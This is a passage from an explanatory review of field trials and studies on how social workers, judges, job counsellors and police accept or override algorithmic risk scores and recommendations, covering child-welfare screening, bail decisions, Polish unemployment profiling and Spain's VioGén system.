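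The topics were hard to interpret, so the researchers also made lists of words that they expected to become more common. Words about siblings and custody appeared in the notes for 59% of children without the score and about 63% with it ($p = 0.059$). Words about time and urgency appeared for 65% without the score and about 69% with it ($p = 0.039$). The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the list includes "past", "prior" and "history" as well as "new" and "current". This percentage would also rise if teams talked more about the family's record.

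The results fit the explanation. Almost all the reduction in harm came from the harder cases, whether those are defined as cases where the notes recorded some uncertainty, the discussion took at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been in hospital with a possible sign of maltreatment. Meetings did not become noticeably shorter, so if the score saved the teams any effort, they seem to have used it on the rest of the case.

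The county had deliberately kept the model's inputs narrow, partly to remind staff that their own diligence still mattered. Including the allegation might have made the score more accurate, but the teams would then have had less information that the score didn't already reflect. Grimon and Mills suggest that the narrow inputs and the habit of deciding in groups may both have helped. The trial varied neither, so it could not test either suggestion.

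### Risk and the benefit of acting

There is another reason why it could be right to pass over a high score. Write $Y_i(0)$ for the harm that child $i$ will suffer if nobody investigates and $Y_i(1)$ for the harm if somebody does. The benefit of investigating is

$$\beta_i = Y_i(0) - Y_i(1).$$

A risk score is at best a guide to $Y_i(0)$, the outcome for family $i$ without a visit. An agency that can visit only some families, and wants to prevent as much harm as possible, should choose those with the largest $\beta_i$, the harm a visit would prevent.

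Suppose, using invented figures, that one child has a 40% chance of serious injury, which an investigation would reduce only to 36% because a caseworker already visits every week. Another child has a 20% chance, which an investigation would reduce to 8%. Software that ranks by risk puts the first child ahead of the second, but investigating 100 children like the first would prevent 4 injuries, while investigating 100 like the second would prevent 12. The jailed teenager in Allegheny was an extreme example of this problem.

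The Colorado figures give a rough idea of how much more the investigations achieved. Both groups of children had about the same number of them, so if the score worked only by changing which children staff chose, the whole fall in harm must come from a larger average benefit per investigation. A fall of 0.05 standard deviations across all children, with 30% of them investigated, implies a gain of

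$$\frac{0.05}{0.30} \approx 0.17$$

standard deviations for each investigation. That is about a third of the difference in harm between children who enter foster care and children who don't. It is a lot to get from displaying a number, and the true figure may well be lower. The 90% confidence interval for the overall effect would allow anything from 0.03 to 0.30.

These results don't prove that staff considered $\beta_i$. A child in no danger gains nothing from an investigation, so spotting danger more accurately would also raise the average benefit. *Better Together?* suggests that staff may have weighed benefits, but the tests of which children were not investigated give stronger evidence that staff judged danger more accurately.

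### Would the score alone have done as well?

Grimon and Mills also conclude that staff with the score did at least as well as the score would have done alone. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the fall in injuries, because the score alone did not decide any family's case in the trial. State law did not allow it to, since some allegations require an investigation whatever the score and others do not permit one. Grimon and Mills therefore used two methods to estimate what would have happened if the score had decided alone.

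For a full handover to the software, they ranked the control group by score and supposed that the agency would investigate the top 30%. Where this agreed with what the staff had done, they could use the child's actual outcome. Where staff had investigated a child whom the ranking would skip, they assumed that skipping the child would have done no harm, which favours the software. The remaining children were those whom staff had left alone and the ranking would pick. Nobody knows what an investigation would have done for them, so the researchers tried a range of values. If $y_i$ is the harm that the child went on to suffer, $R$ is the assumed benefit of an investigation and $\underline{H}$ is the lowest possible value of the harm index, the estimated outcome is

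$$\max(y_i - R,\ \underline{H}).$$

For any $R$ below one standard deviation, children whose cases went to staff with the score had better outcomes than this generous estimate for the score alone, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. For larger values of $R$, the two were about equal.

The other exercise tested whether the agency should have made investigation compulsory at the top of the scale, as Allegheny did by default. In the control group, children with a score of 20 whom staff decided not to investigate later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. A compulsory rule would have required staff to investigate them. When staff could see the score, the children with a 20 whom they did not investigate were only 0.1 standard deviations above the average ($p = 0.070$ for the improvement). In that group, a compulsory rule would have added investigations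 mostly of children who were doing about as well as the average child in the trial.

This second exercise uses the children's actual outcomes and seems more persuasive than the first. But it covers only a few children at one score, and the full-handover estimate assumes that an investigation would help every child by the same amount $R$. Neither exercise shows how a better model would perform. Grimon and Mills calculated that a perfect forecast of later harm would do better than staff using the score if an investigation prevents more than half a standard deviation of harm. No such forecast exists, but software has room to improve.

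### Very little certainty about disparities

According to the 2025 draft, access to the score halved the gaps in harm between groups of children. The estimates in the current version are larger, but none is statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Gap in later harm | Estimated reduction with the score | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|
| Black children and others | 62% | 0.55 |
| Hispanic children and others | 82% | 0.16 |
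| Girls and boys | 80% | 0.10 |
| Families on food assistance and others | 55% | 0.17 |

Only 170 of the children were recorded as Black, and for 29% of the sample the county had no record of race at all.

The evidence on who gets investigated is somewhat better. Without the score, staff investigated Black children with below-average risk far more often than other children at the same level, and with the score that gap almost vanished ($p = 0.03$). This result lends some support to the before-and-after findings from Allegheny. It holds when the researchers drop children of unknown race, but not when they add hospital data on race or run the analysis they registered before the trial, which uses the full scale from 1 to 20 instead of splitting it in half. The change in the gap across all scores together was not significant either.

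Investigating the top 30% by score would have included more Hispanic children and more children from low-income families than staff chose without the score. Staff who saw the score did not reproduce that pattern. This outcome was not guaranteed, since some bail judges have widened racial gaps by overriding scores.

### Northampton County, where staff moved towards the score

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial of almost the same size that found a different pattern of behaviour. It took place later in the process, among supervisors overseeing investigations.

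| | Colorado | Northampton County |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to investigate a family | Which cases need closer scrutiny |
| Who sees the score | Teams of social workers | Supervisors |
| Size and length | 4,681 children, 17 months | 4,752 child referrals, 14 months |
| What changed | Which children staff investigated, with no shift towards high scores | More foster care and services for children at the highest predicted risk |
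| Effect on children | Fewer hospital visits for injuries | Fewer later referrals for maltreatment |

Supervisors who received the score alongside the usual case records made much the same decisions about lower-risk children. For children at the highest risk, they moved their decisions in the direction the score indicated, and later referrals fell. If supervisors had been right to discount high scores before, following them more closely should have made outcomes worse. The trial therefore suggests that the score contained useful information that supervisors had been missing or underrating. It is good evidence for giving officials a prediction, but it offers less support for the idea that officials add private information than the Colorado evidence does.

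The trials' results may differ because they involved different decisions. A team screening a referral has an allegation that the software has not taken into account, and is deciding whether to investigate. A supervisor at a later stage is deciding whom to help or remove, and an estimate of serious risk may be more relevant to that decision. This is speculation, since the counties also differ in their software, staff and families.

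Later referrals are also a less reliable outcome measure than injuries, because they happen only when a teacher, doctor or neighbour reports something. Placing more children in foster care could reduce referrals without any improvement at home, because those children no longer live with the parents whom people might report. Services could increase referrals by bringing more professionals into the home. In Colorado, the score had no detectable effect on either removals or repeat referrals.

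Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. Together with the Colorado results, this offers some reassurance to people who feared that scores would make matters worse, but it falls far short of showing that scores help.

### Counties where the score changed little

A much larger study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), suggests that the effects may be smaller in ordinary use. It examined about 130,000 observations from a large county in the western United States between 2020 and 2023. Rhema Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool used in the Colorado trial and the research programme that supported that trial. Because of a technical limitation, the county's computers could display the score in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. After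 the tool was introduced, the researchers compared the change in morning decisions with the change in afternoon decisions, so that anything affecting the whole office would cancel out.

Morning teams investigated somewhat fewer low-risk referrals, and when they opened a case, they more often chose the less intrusive assessment. Nothing changed for higher-risk referrals. The effects on low-risk cases were small and faded after the first months. Haim and Vaithianathan attribute this to office routines and staff discretion.

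Something similar may have happened in the Colorado trial. Grimon and Mills divided the children into four groups by date and found no benefit in the last group. They point out that those children had the least time to show any effect, and that the control group's scores became visible soon afterwards. That may be the whole explanation, but a 17-month trial can't rule out that the teams had begun to lose interest in the scores.

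Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran another randomised trial, in Douglas County, Colorado, which was too small to settle whether the score helped. The trial assigned the score to teams on particular days, so a family reported twice could have a score at one meeting and none at the next, which makes it hard to measure longer-term outcomes for children. Unlike the others, this trial produced recordings of the meetings.

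Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 of these meetings, covering 207 referrals, some with a score and some without. They found only two cases in which staff changed their decision because of a high score. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. When a score differed from their own view, they said the software gave too much weight to old history or to particular risk factors, or lacked context. They did not object in principle to using it.

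Eiermann and colleagues treat this discounting as a reason why such tools have modest effects. Yet the staff's complaints accurately described how the software worked, and *Better Together?* presents much the same behaviour as expertise. The count of two changed decisions may also understate the score's influence, because a score can lead a team to ask one more question about custody without anybody remarking on it. But people who want to keep their original opinion can also say, just as sincerely, that a score lacks context, and a reader of the transcript could not distinguish this from expertise. Grimon and Mills could partly tell the two apart only because they had hospital records for the children whom the teams had decided not to visit.

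## Judges who depart from bail recommendations

If a judge jails a defendant whom the software recommended releasing, nobody can see whether he would have come back for his trial, so courts have no equivalent of Colorado's hospital records for the defendants they keep in jail. Economists have still found a way to estimate how well judges override recommendations, and in the city they studied, most judges did it badly.

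### How a score becomes a recommendation

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Judges often set money bail, a sum the defendant must post to get out. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who faced drug, traffic and gun charges in 2018. The judge set his bail at $7,500. He couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

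A bail score predicts pretrial misconduct, which usually means missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends. The score that Kentucky used from March 2011 was a checklist of twelve questions with a maximum of 24 points. Among other items, a defendant got seven points for having another case pending, two for earlier misdemeanour convictions and two for lacking a settled local address. Scores like this rank people moderately well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, in which a defendant who went on to commit misconduct would score higher than one who did not between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

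A bail recommendation depends on the defendant's risk score and on the cut-off someone has chosen for changing the advice. In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature recommended release without money bail for everyone who scored below 14. That covered about 90% of cases, although judges had been granting such release in only 32%. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, notes that a cut-off matching judges' earlier practice would have been about 4. A judge who departs from a recommendation may therefore think the score misstates the defendant's risk, or may accept the score but prefer a different cut-off.

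### Grading overrides when outcomes are missing

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Software scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with a 6 on the arrest scale, about 16% of cases. Judges released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

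The study's figures imply that about 29% of the defendants released through lenient overrides missed court or were arrested again. Roughly 71% of these overrides therefore look correct, but a judge who chose defendants at random would have looked good too, because most defendants, including most of those with high scores, attend court and aren't arrested again. The harsh overrides have no such outcomes, because a defendant in jail can't miss court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced the same obstacle when they compared judges with an algorithm in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Researchers can't just ignore the jailed defendants, since the judges presumably had reasons for jailing them and not others.

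Angelova and colleagues got round this by using the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges more or less at random within each shift. Every judge therefore saw a similar mix of people, but some judges were much more lenient than others. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants and 10% of those released misbehave. A second judge releases 90%, of whom 11% misbehave, and a third releases 98%, of whom 11.8% misbehave. These points lie on a straight line that reaches 12% when everyone is released. Because the judges had similar defendants, 12% is a reasonable estimate of the share of all low-scoring defendants who would misbehave if released, including those the stricter judges jailed.

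The researchers repeated this for a series of cut-offs to work out how much misconduct would have followed if the software had released the lowest-scoring 70%, 80% or 90% of defendants. They then compared each judge with the software at that judge's own release rate, so a judge who released 85% of defendants was measured against releasing the 85% with the lowest scores. A judge who agreed with the software's ranking and only wanted a different cut-off would have the same misconduct rate as the software, so any gap must come from which people the judge chose to release.

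### Most judges did worse than the software

Among the defendants whom judges released, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the software had chosen the same number of people to release. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the software and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random.

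The totals show how experienced judges could do worse than chance. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released misbehaved. If every defendant had been released, an estimated 14.7% would have misbehaved. So out of every 100 defendants, about 13.2 misbehaved after release, and only about 1.5 of the 17 in jail would have done so if released. On these figures, the jailed defendants would have misbehaved at a lower rate, about 9%, than those the judges released.

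That 9% is very uncertain, however. Moving the 14.7% up or down by its standard error of one point would change the 9% to about 15% or 3%. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points, so it's quite possible that fewer than half of the judges did worse than chance. The evidence that most judges did worse than the software is much firmer, because the 90% has a standard error of only 6 points. But the group that did better could still be twice as large as estimated, or not exist.

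The law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they could not defend a poor record by citing retribution. To test whether the judges' record reflected more concern about violence than about missed court dates, the researchers counted missed dates, new arrests and violent arrests separately, and then weighted each offence by its cost to society. The results barely changed. The judges also did not seem to be giving up accuracy for fairness. About a third of them had a smaller gap than the software between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, and the more accurate judges tended to be fairer.

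### What set the better judges apart

To find out what the better judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues split the 62 judges into those who were very likely worse than the software and everyone else. The second group is larger than the 10% because it includes any judge with more than a one-in-ten chance of matching or beating the software. Judges in the two groups overrode recommendations about equally often, at similar scores, and gave similar weight to the facts behind the score. Experience, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

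The judges had few facts that the score did not use. They generally decided before the hearing, from a written report that included the score, and then announced the decision by video link in under five minutes, typically without asking the defendant anything. Their extra information came mostly from a few other lines in the report, which described the charges in detail, gave the defendant's address and telephone number if there was one, and sometimes included a warning from a court officer.

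The researchers tested how judges used this information by training a model to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The model captures the judges' general habits but not how they used other facts. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The weaker judges' misconduct rates were 3.5 percentage points above the software's, but their predictable habits explained only 0.7 of those points. Inconsistency seems to explain most of the rest.

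The weaker judges were more likely to detain people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither was a strong sign of risk. They gave too little weight to the court officers' warnings, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better judges reported paying more attention to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race.

The weaker judges also released fewer defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a killing or another serious violent felony while free awaiting trial. Over their next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among released defendants did not measurably fall.

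Angelova and colleagues still described this evidence as "suggestive" when the *Review of Economic Studies* published the paper, and that seems right. The difference between the two groups' reactions to a shocking case is only borderline statistically significant, as are the survey results. The researchers also sorted judges by their results, so the better group probably includes some who were lucky. Luck doesn't explain all of the difference, because judges' records in the first half of the cases predicted their records in the second half fairly well (a correlation of 0.64). But the better judges also ordered supervision and drug or alcohol conditions more often. If those conditions kept people out of trouble, these judges may have been better at helping defendants without being better at predicting their behavior.

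### A recommendation as cover

Albright offers another explanation for how judges react to shocking cases. A judge who has just seen a released defendant accused of murder may be more afraid of bad publicity, even if the next defendant seems no more dangerous. Only lenient mistakes carry that risk, because nobody finds out that a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released.

Her model of the decision can be put in one line. Let $p$ be the chance that the defendant will misbehave if released, and $B$ the blame that the judge would then suffer. Let $d$ be the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and $J$ the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The judge sets money bail if

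$$pB > dJ.$$

With invented values of $d = 0.5$, $J = 1$ and $B = 5$, the judge sets money bail for anyone with more than a 10% chance of misconduct. When the legislature recommends release, the judge can cite that recommendation if the defendant commits misconduct. If this halves the blame, the threshold rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% chance of misconduct is then released without money bail, even though the judge's opinion of him has not changed.

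Albright could test this in Kentucky, which had used risk scores since 1976. Court officers calculated the scores the same way just before and just after the 2011 law, and they could already tell a judge over the telephone that a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. The law added the recommendation, which a judge could override by saying a couple of words such as "flight risk". Megan Stevenson first studied the law's overall effects in 2018, and Albright set out to isolate the effect of the recommendation. If judges used the software only for information, the recommendation should have made no difference, because it followed automatically from the risk level they already had.

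After the law, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose from 31% by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants. Albright also compared people on either side of the cut-off score of 14. After the law, defendants just below it were 12.7 points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. The gap had been 6.5 points before the law, when the label "high risk" and differences in criminal record already contributed to it. Albright estimates that the recommendation accounted for the remaining 6.2 points.

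The law also required judges to hear the risk level, which had previously been optional, so this change may account for part of the effect. Albright estimates that judges had already been hearing it in about 80% of cases, and adjusting for the remaining cases lowers the effect to between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants at the cut-off had been avoiding money bail, so lenient decisions for this group rose by 30% to 40%.

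The result is perhaps more convincing for the most obviously harmless defendants, who faced only a misdemeanour charge and scored zero on the checklist. Judges learned nothing from hearing that these defendants were low risk, but the rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

A judge may follow a recommendation they know is wrong because doing so protects them from blame, which is different from automation bias. Teaching such judges to spot the software's errors would achieve little, but changing who takes the blame might help a lot. The wish for cover can also make judges harsher when the recommendation is harsh. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned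 to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

Nobody has measured the blame itself, though, and other explanations would also fit the Kentucky figures. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) treats a recommendation as a default that is a burden to depart from. Having to give a reason is a small burden of that kind, and some judges may have felt obliged to do what the legislature asked. An earlier draft of Albright's paper used the phrase "reputational cover", while her later summary refers more broadly to "the cost of certain decisions". She also had less than three months of data from before the law. And because she measured bail decisions, not what defendants did next, her study can't show whether the decisions improved. If fear of blame had been making judges too strict, cover from that blame may have improved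 their decisions.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, followed what happened to defendants. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history, was provided at a random half of eligible first hearings. A second formula turned the score into a recommendation for cash bail or a "signature bond", which means release without paying anything. In May 2018, Commissioner Brian Asmus heard the case of a man who faced several misdemeanour charges and had once missed court. Asmus called it a "close call" and followed the recommendation to release the man, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail*.

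Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that the score influenced decisions but had no detectable effect on new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the score was available and 58% when it was not. The share of defendants who committed a new offence was 28% with the score and 27% without it. A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that all eligible defendants in custody in the county would have a score from January 2020, four years before the summary of the final results.

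Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of effect. First, the score did not distinguish well between defendants in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. Second, bail itself may have deterred hardly anyone. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If so, even perfect predictions could have prevented very little misconduct.

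### One judge, a score and a language model

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data from the same trial to test whether the score made decisions more accurate. The data cover 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial, all decided by one judge who saw scores in some cases but not others. They count a decision as accurate if it sets cash bail for someone who would misbehave on a signature bond, or a signature bond for someone who would not. Defendants who paid the bail and went home still count as having received cash bail.

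Randomisation lets researchers compare the judge's accuracy with and without the score even though some outcomes are missing. The two halves of the trial should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Suppose each half has 1,000 cases. In the half with scores, 700 people get signature bonds and behave well, compared with 680 in the other half. The half with scores should then contain about 20 fewer people who were given cash bail but would have behaved well on a signature bond, even if nobody can tell who they were.

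When the comparison used the real data, the score made no detectable difference to the accuracy of the judge's decisions. The judge departed from the recommendation in 30% of cases without the score and in about 25% with it. The judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, though the score slightly changed who received it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the score alone had determined bail, which it never did in the trial. In most disagreements, the score recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, so the records show what those defendants did after release. In the opposite cases, about 8% of the total, the researchers allowed for every possible outcome. Even on the assumptions most favorable to the score, following it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. They then gave the same facts to Llama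 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between bail and release. Its decisions were also harsher than the judge's and less accurate overall. Current models are far more capable, but a better model would still have had only those facts and instructions that did not specify how much risk was too much.

Much of the judge's advantage may come from leniency. The formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the judge imposed it in 25%. Only 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, so nearly all cash bail was needless if violence is the outcome that matters. If bail deters as few people as Griffin and colleagues think, giving everybody a signature bond would have been wrong in roughly 5% of cases, less often than either the judge or the formula.

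The ranking also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For violent crime, the judge did better than the score if one needless cash bail counted at least 0.35 times as much as one wrongly granted signature bond. For missed court dates, a needless cash bail had to count at least 1.63 times as much. Below those levels, the data did not show which was better, and the score did not do better at any weighting the researchers tried.

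### Why the two comparisons came out differently

Judges did worse than the software in the mid-Atlantic city, but a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, did better than it. This is partly because the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues had the software release as many people as each judge did, which removes any advantage from leniency and tests only who ranks defendants better. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations with the cut-off that the designers had chosen. A cut-off that is too harsh can turn a good score into bad recommendations, and a county could fix that by changing only the cut-off. The scores also differed in quality. The city's score ranked defendants nearly as well as a more sophisticated model did, whereas Dane County's barely separated high-risk defendants from low-risk ones. The Dane County result also comes from a single judge, who may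 be unusually good.

Every judge in the city study had the score, so the study can't show whether they would have done even worse without it. Dane County had hearings with and without the score, and the score did not help. Neither study found that judges and software together generally did better than either alone. The child-protection teams in Colorado may have done better because they could discuss a new allegation that the score had not taken into account. A judge reading a short report for a five-minute hearing has much less information to add.

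The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the better ones reliably, which makes it hard to let only those judges override the software. The researchers estimate that automating every decision would prevent about 300 offences a year at the same release rates, but it would discard whatever the better judges contribute, including their smaller racial gaps. Software can produce such gaps even when it does not use race. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) found that an algorithm trained on New York City cases recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants who were equally likely to misbehave.

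None of these measures of accuracy covers everything a judge may have to consider. Suppose one defendant has a 15% chance of missing court and another, the only carer for three children, has an 18% chance. Jailing the carer would do more harm, so a judge might reasonably release her despite her higher risk. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law would not allow that, because family circumstances count only if they affect the risk of misconduct. In Dane County, judges have to balance public safety and the running of the courts against the downsides of jail, so the same decision could be a legitimate local adjustment. If she then missed her court date, Ben-Michael and colleagues' method would still count the decision as a mistake.

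## Job centres in Poland and police in Spain, where recommendations mostly stand

The judge in Dane County departed from about a quarter of the score's recommendations, and hotline staff in Allegheny County rejected about a third of the flags for mandatory investigation. Counsellors in Polish job centres, by contrast, changed fewer than one recommendation in a hundred in the first months of a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups. Spanish police officers keep about 95% of the grades that software gives to women who report a violent partner. Such low override rates can't prove that officials have stopped thinking, partly because in Poland and Spain the official who may reject the recommendation also enters the answers that produce it.

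### Twenty-four questions and three profiles

Polish job centres profiled unemployed people from May 2014 to June 2019. They had far too little money to offer everyone training, internships or subsidised work, and the labour ministry wanted every office to ration these by the same criteria. The software used the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers, such as the person's age, sex, education and time out of work, from the job centre's records. For the other sixteen, a counsellor interviewed the person and matched each reply to an answer on a fixed list.

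One question asked people what they were ready to do to improve their chances of work. The listed answers included moving house, commuting for more than an hour and a half each way, and working without a contract. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the ministry advised counsellors not to show people the list, in case they picked answers to get a particular result, so people had to think of these answers unprompted.

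Each answer was worth points, which the software combined into one score for "distance from the labour market" and another for "readiness" to work. It then used fixed cut-offs to recommend a profile. The shares below come from *Poland*, an AlgorithmWatch article by the legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas.

| Profile | Intended for | Help available | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People likely to find work soon | Job placement, with other help such as a business grant in justified cases | 2–5% |
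| II | People who needed some support | The full range, if the office had the money | About two thirds |
| III | People far from finding work | Special programmes and outsourced services, where these existed | About 30% |

Few offices ran the special programmes, so most people in profile III got almost nothing. In one job centre, counsellors saw some people in profile II every week but those in profile III as rarely as twice a year.

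Some people did not mind being placed in profile III, because it freed them from most of the duties that came with help and they still got the free health insurance that came with registering as unemployed. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* ("Profiling help for an unemployed person"), reports that the questionnaire eventually spread online and that some people learned which answers would get them left alone. A wrong profile could therefore suit the person who received it, although it could also shut out someone who wanted help.

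### How many profiles counsellors changed

Counsellors in Polish job centres had the final say. Ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska show that they changed 0.58% of profiles, although about half of the counsellors had changed at least one. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?") by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) reports that in nearly a third of job centres, nobody changed any profiles.

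The 0.58% covers only the first half-year, when offices had to profile everyone already registered as well as new arrivals, though people often quote it for the whole five years. Counsellors probably made more changes later, but the rate stayed below 4%.

At launch, open overrides affected about one profile in 170, so they can't have raised or lowered the accuracy of the results by more than that.

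### Time, warnings and poor guidance

In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor. The average profiling interview that December took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. The following year, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Many interviews also took place in shared offices, where a person might not want to mention an illness or a criminal record.

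Counsellors could accept the recommended profile without explanation, but they had to type a justification to change it, and an on-screen message warned that the system recorded every change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska name the extra work and the prospect of ministry checks as reasons for the low rate of changes. AlgorithmWatch also mentions that counsellors feared their supervisors' reaction if somebody later questioned the decision. These pressures varied by office. In some offices counsellors effectively left the decision to the computer, while in others they treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment.

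The ministry's handbook was also not much help. It told counsellors that they could change a profile if a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers. That is advice for catching dishonest clients, and would not prompt a counsellor to check whether the software had misjudged an honest one.

Flaszyńska puts more of the blame on training. Staff complained that a profile prevented them from helping someone, even though they had assigned the profile themselves and could change it. In Flaszyńska's view, nobody had made clear to them that the tool was there to assist their judgement. This seems partly right, but a counsellor with only five minutes and a warning on the screen might understand the rules and still leave the profile unchanged.

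Some of the staff's complaints were about problems that an override could not fix. In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job centres, 88% said that the help attached to the profiles was unsuitable. A counsellor could move someone to a different package but could not create a new one.

Earlier research on oversight had concentrated on mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on software. In *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system published in the *Journal of European Social Policy*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also influence reviewers. The Polish job centres offer examples of all four: a handbook focused on cheating, huge caseloads, weak training and an on-screen warning. An agency could change any of these without making its staff less prone to automation bias, but not merely by requiring a human reviewer.

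### Adjustments that left no override

Counsellors could also affect the result before the software produced it. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 answers to choose from, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that counsellors dealt with homeless people in three ways. Some chose the nearest answer on the list. One counsellor selected "too much competition" if the main problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and poor job-seeking and self-presentation skills if it seemed to be hygiene. Others asked further questions until they found a listed problem, such as poor health. The third approach was to make sure the person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

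Conditional replies left counsellors just as much discretion. Someone might agree to a three-hour daily commute, but only for good pay. The form had no place for the condition, so the counsellor had to decide whether the reply counted as readiness to commute. Counsellors sometimes didn't ask a question because they thought they already knew the answer, and the unemployed person could not see which answer the counsellor had ticked.

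Managers also found a way around the profiles. The law allowed job centres to give profile I clients extra help in exceptional cases. Offices with better employment results received money for staff bonuses, and one manager told staff to use the exception for motivated people who would probably find work, calling this "picking raisins". These clients received help meant for another profile, but their cases did not count as overrides.

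Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, conclude that such workarounds partly explain why counsellors who were critical of the tool so rarely corrected it openly. The evidence comes mainly from interviews, which can show that counsellors adjusted answers but not how often. The workarounds also differ in kind, since a counsellor who rewords a confusing question may get a truer answer, while one who skips it may be relying on prejudice.

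A counsellor who records a homeless man's problem as "too much competition" may mean well, but the workaround puts a false statement in the man's file and keeps the ministry from learning that its list lacks homelessness. An override with a written reason would have revealed the gap. By making overrides troublesome, the ministry discouraged reports that could have helped it improve the questionnaire.

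Staff in Allegheny County could disagree with a family's score, but they had much less scope to get a different one by changing the family's recorded history, because the score came mostly from databases.

### The court ruling and the end of profiling

Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal, partly because people had no proper way to contest their profile. The judges unanimously rejected that argument, holding that the constitution did not require a separate appeal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16*, 2018). But they struck down the provision that let the minister set the profiling rules by regulation, because parliament had to regulate the use of people's personal data by statute. The provision was to lapse after twelve months.

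Parliament abolished profiling, although it could have kept the system by writing the rules into a statute. Job centres stopped assigning profiles on 15 June 2019. By then the state audit office had also criticised the system, and most job centres had asked for changes. The questionnaire remained as an optional aid.

In January 2020, Flaszyńska asked all 340 job centres whether they could still identify people who were far from finding work. All 317 that replied said they could. Offices are unlikely to admit that they can't, so the answers don't prove that counsellors' judgement was as good as the software's. One office had kept the categories but relabelled them with letters, using A for the old profile I, B and C for profile II, and D for profile III.

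### VioGén and the grades that Spanish police may only raise

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to manage police protection for women who report violence by a current or former male partner. An officer interviews the woman and completes a form, which in recent years has had 35 yes-or-no questions about topics such as weapons, controlling behaviour and money problems. The software then grades the risk of further violence.

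Until 2025 there were five grades. "Extreme" meant round-the-clock protection, "high" meant frequent police checks, and "medium" meant occasional ones. A woman graded "low" could expect little more than telephone contact, and one graded "negligible" received information and the ordinary help available to anyone who reports a crime. Officers reassess open cases with a second form, sooner for the higher grades.

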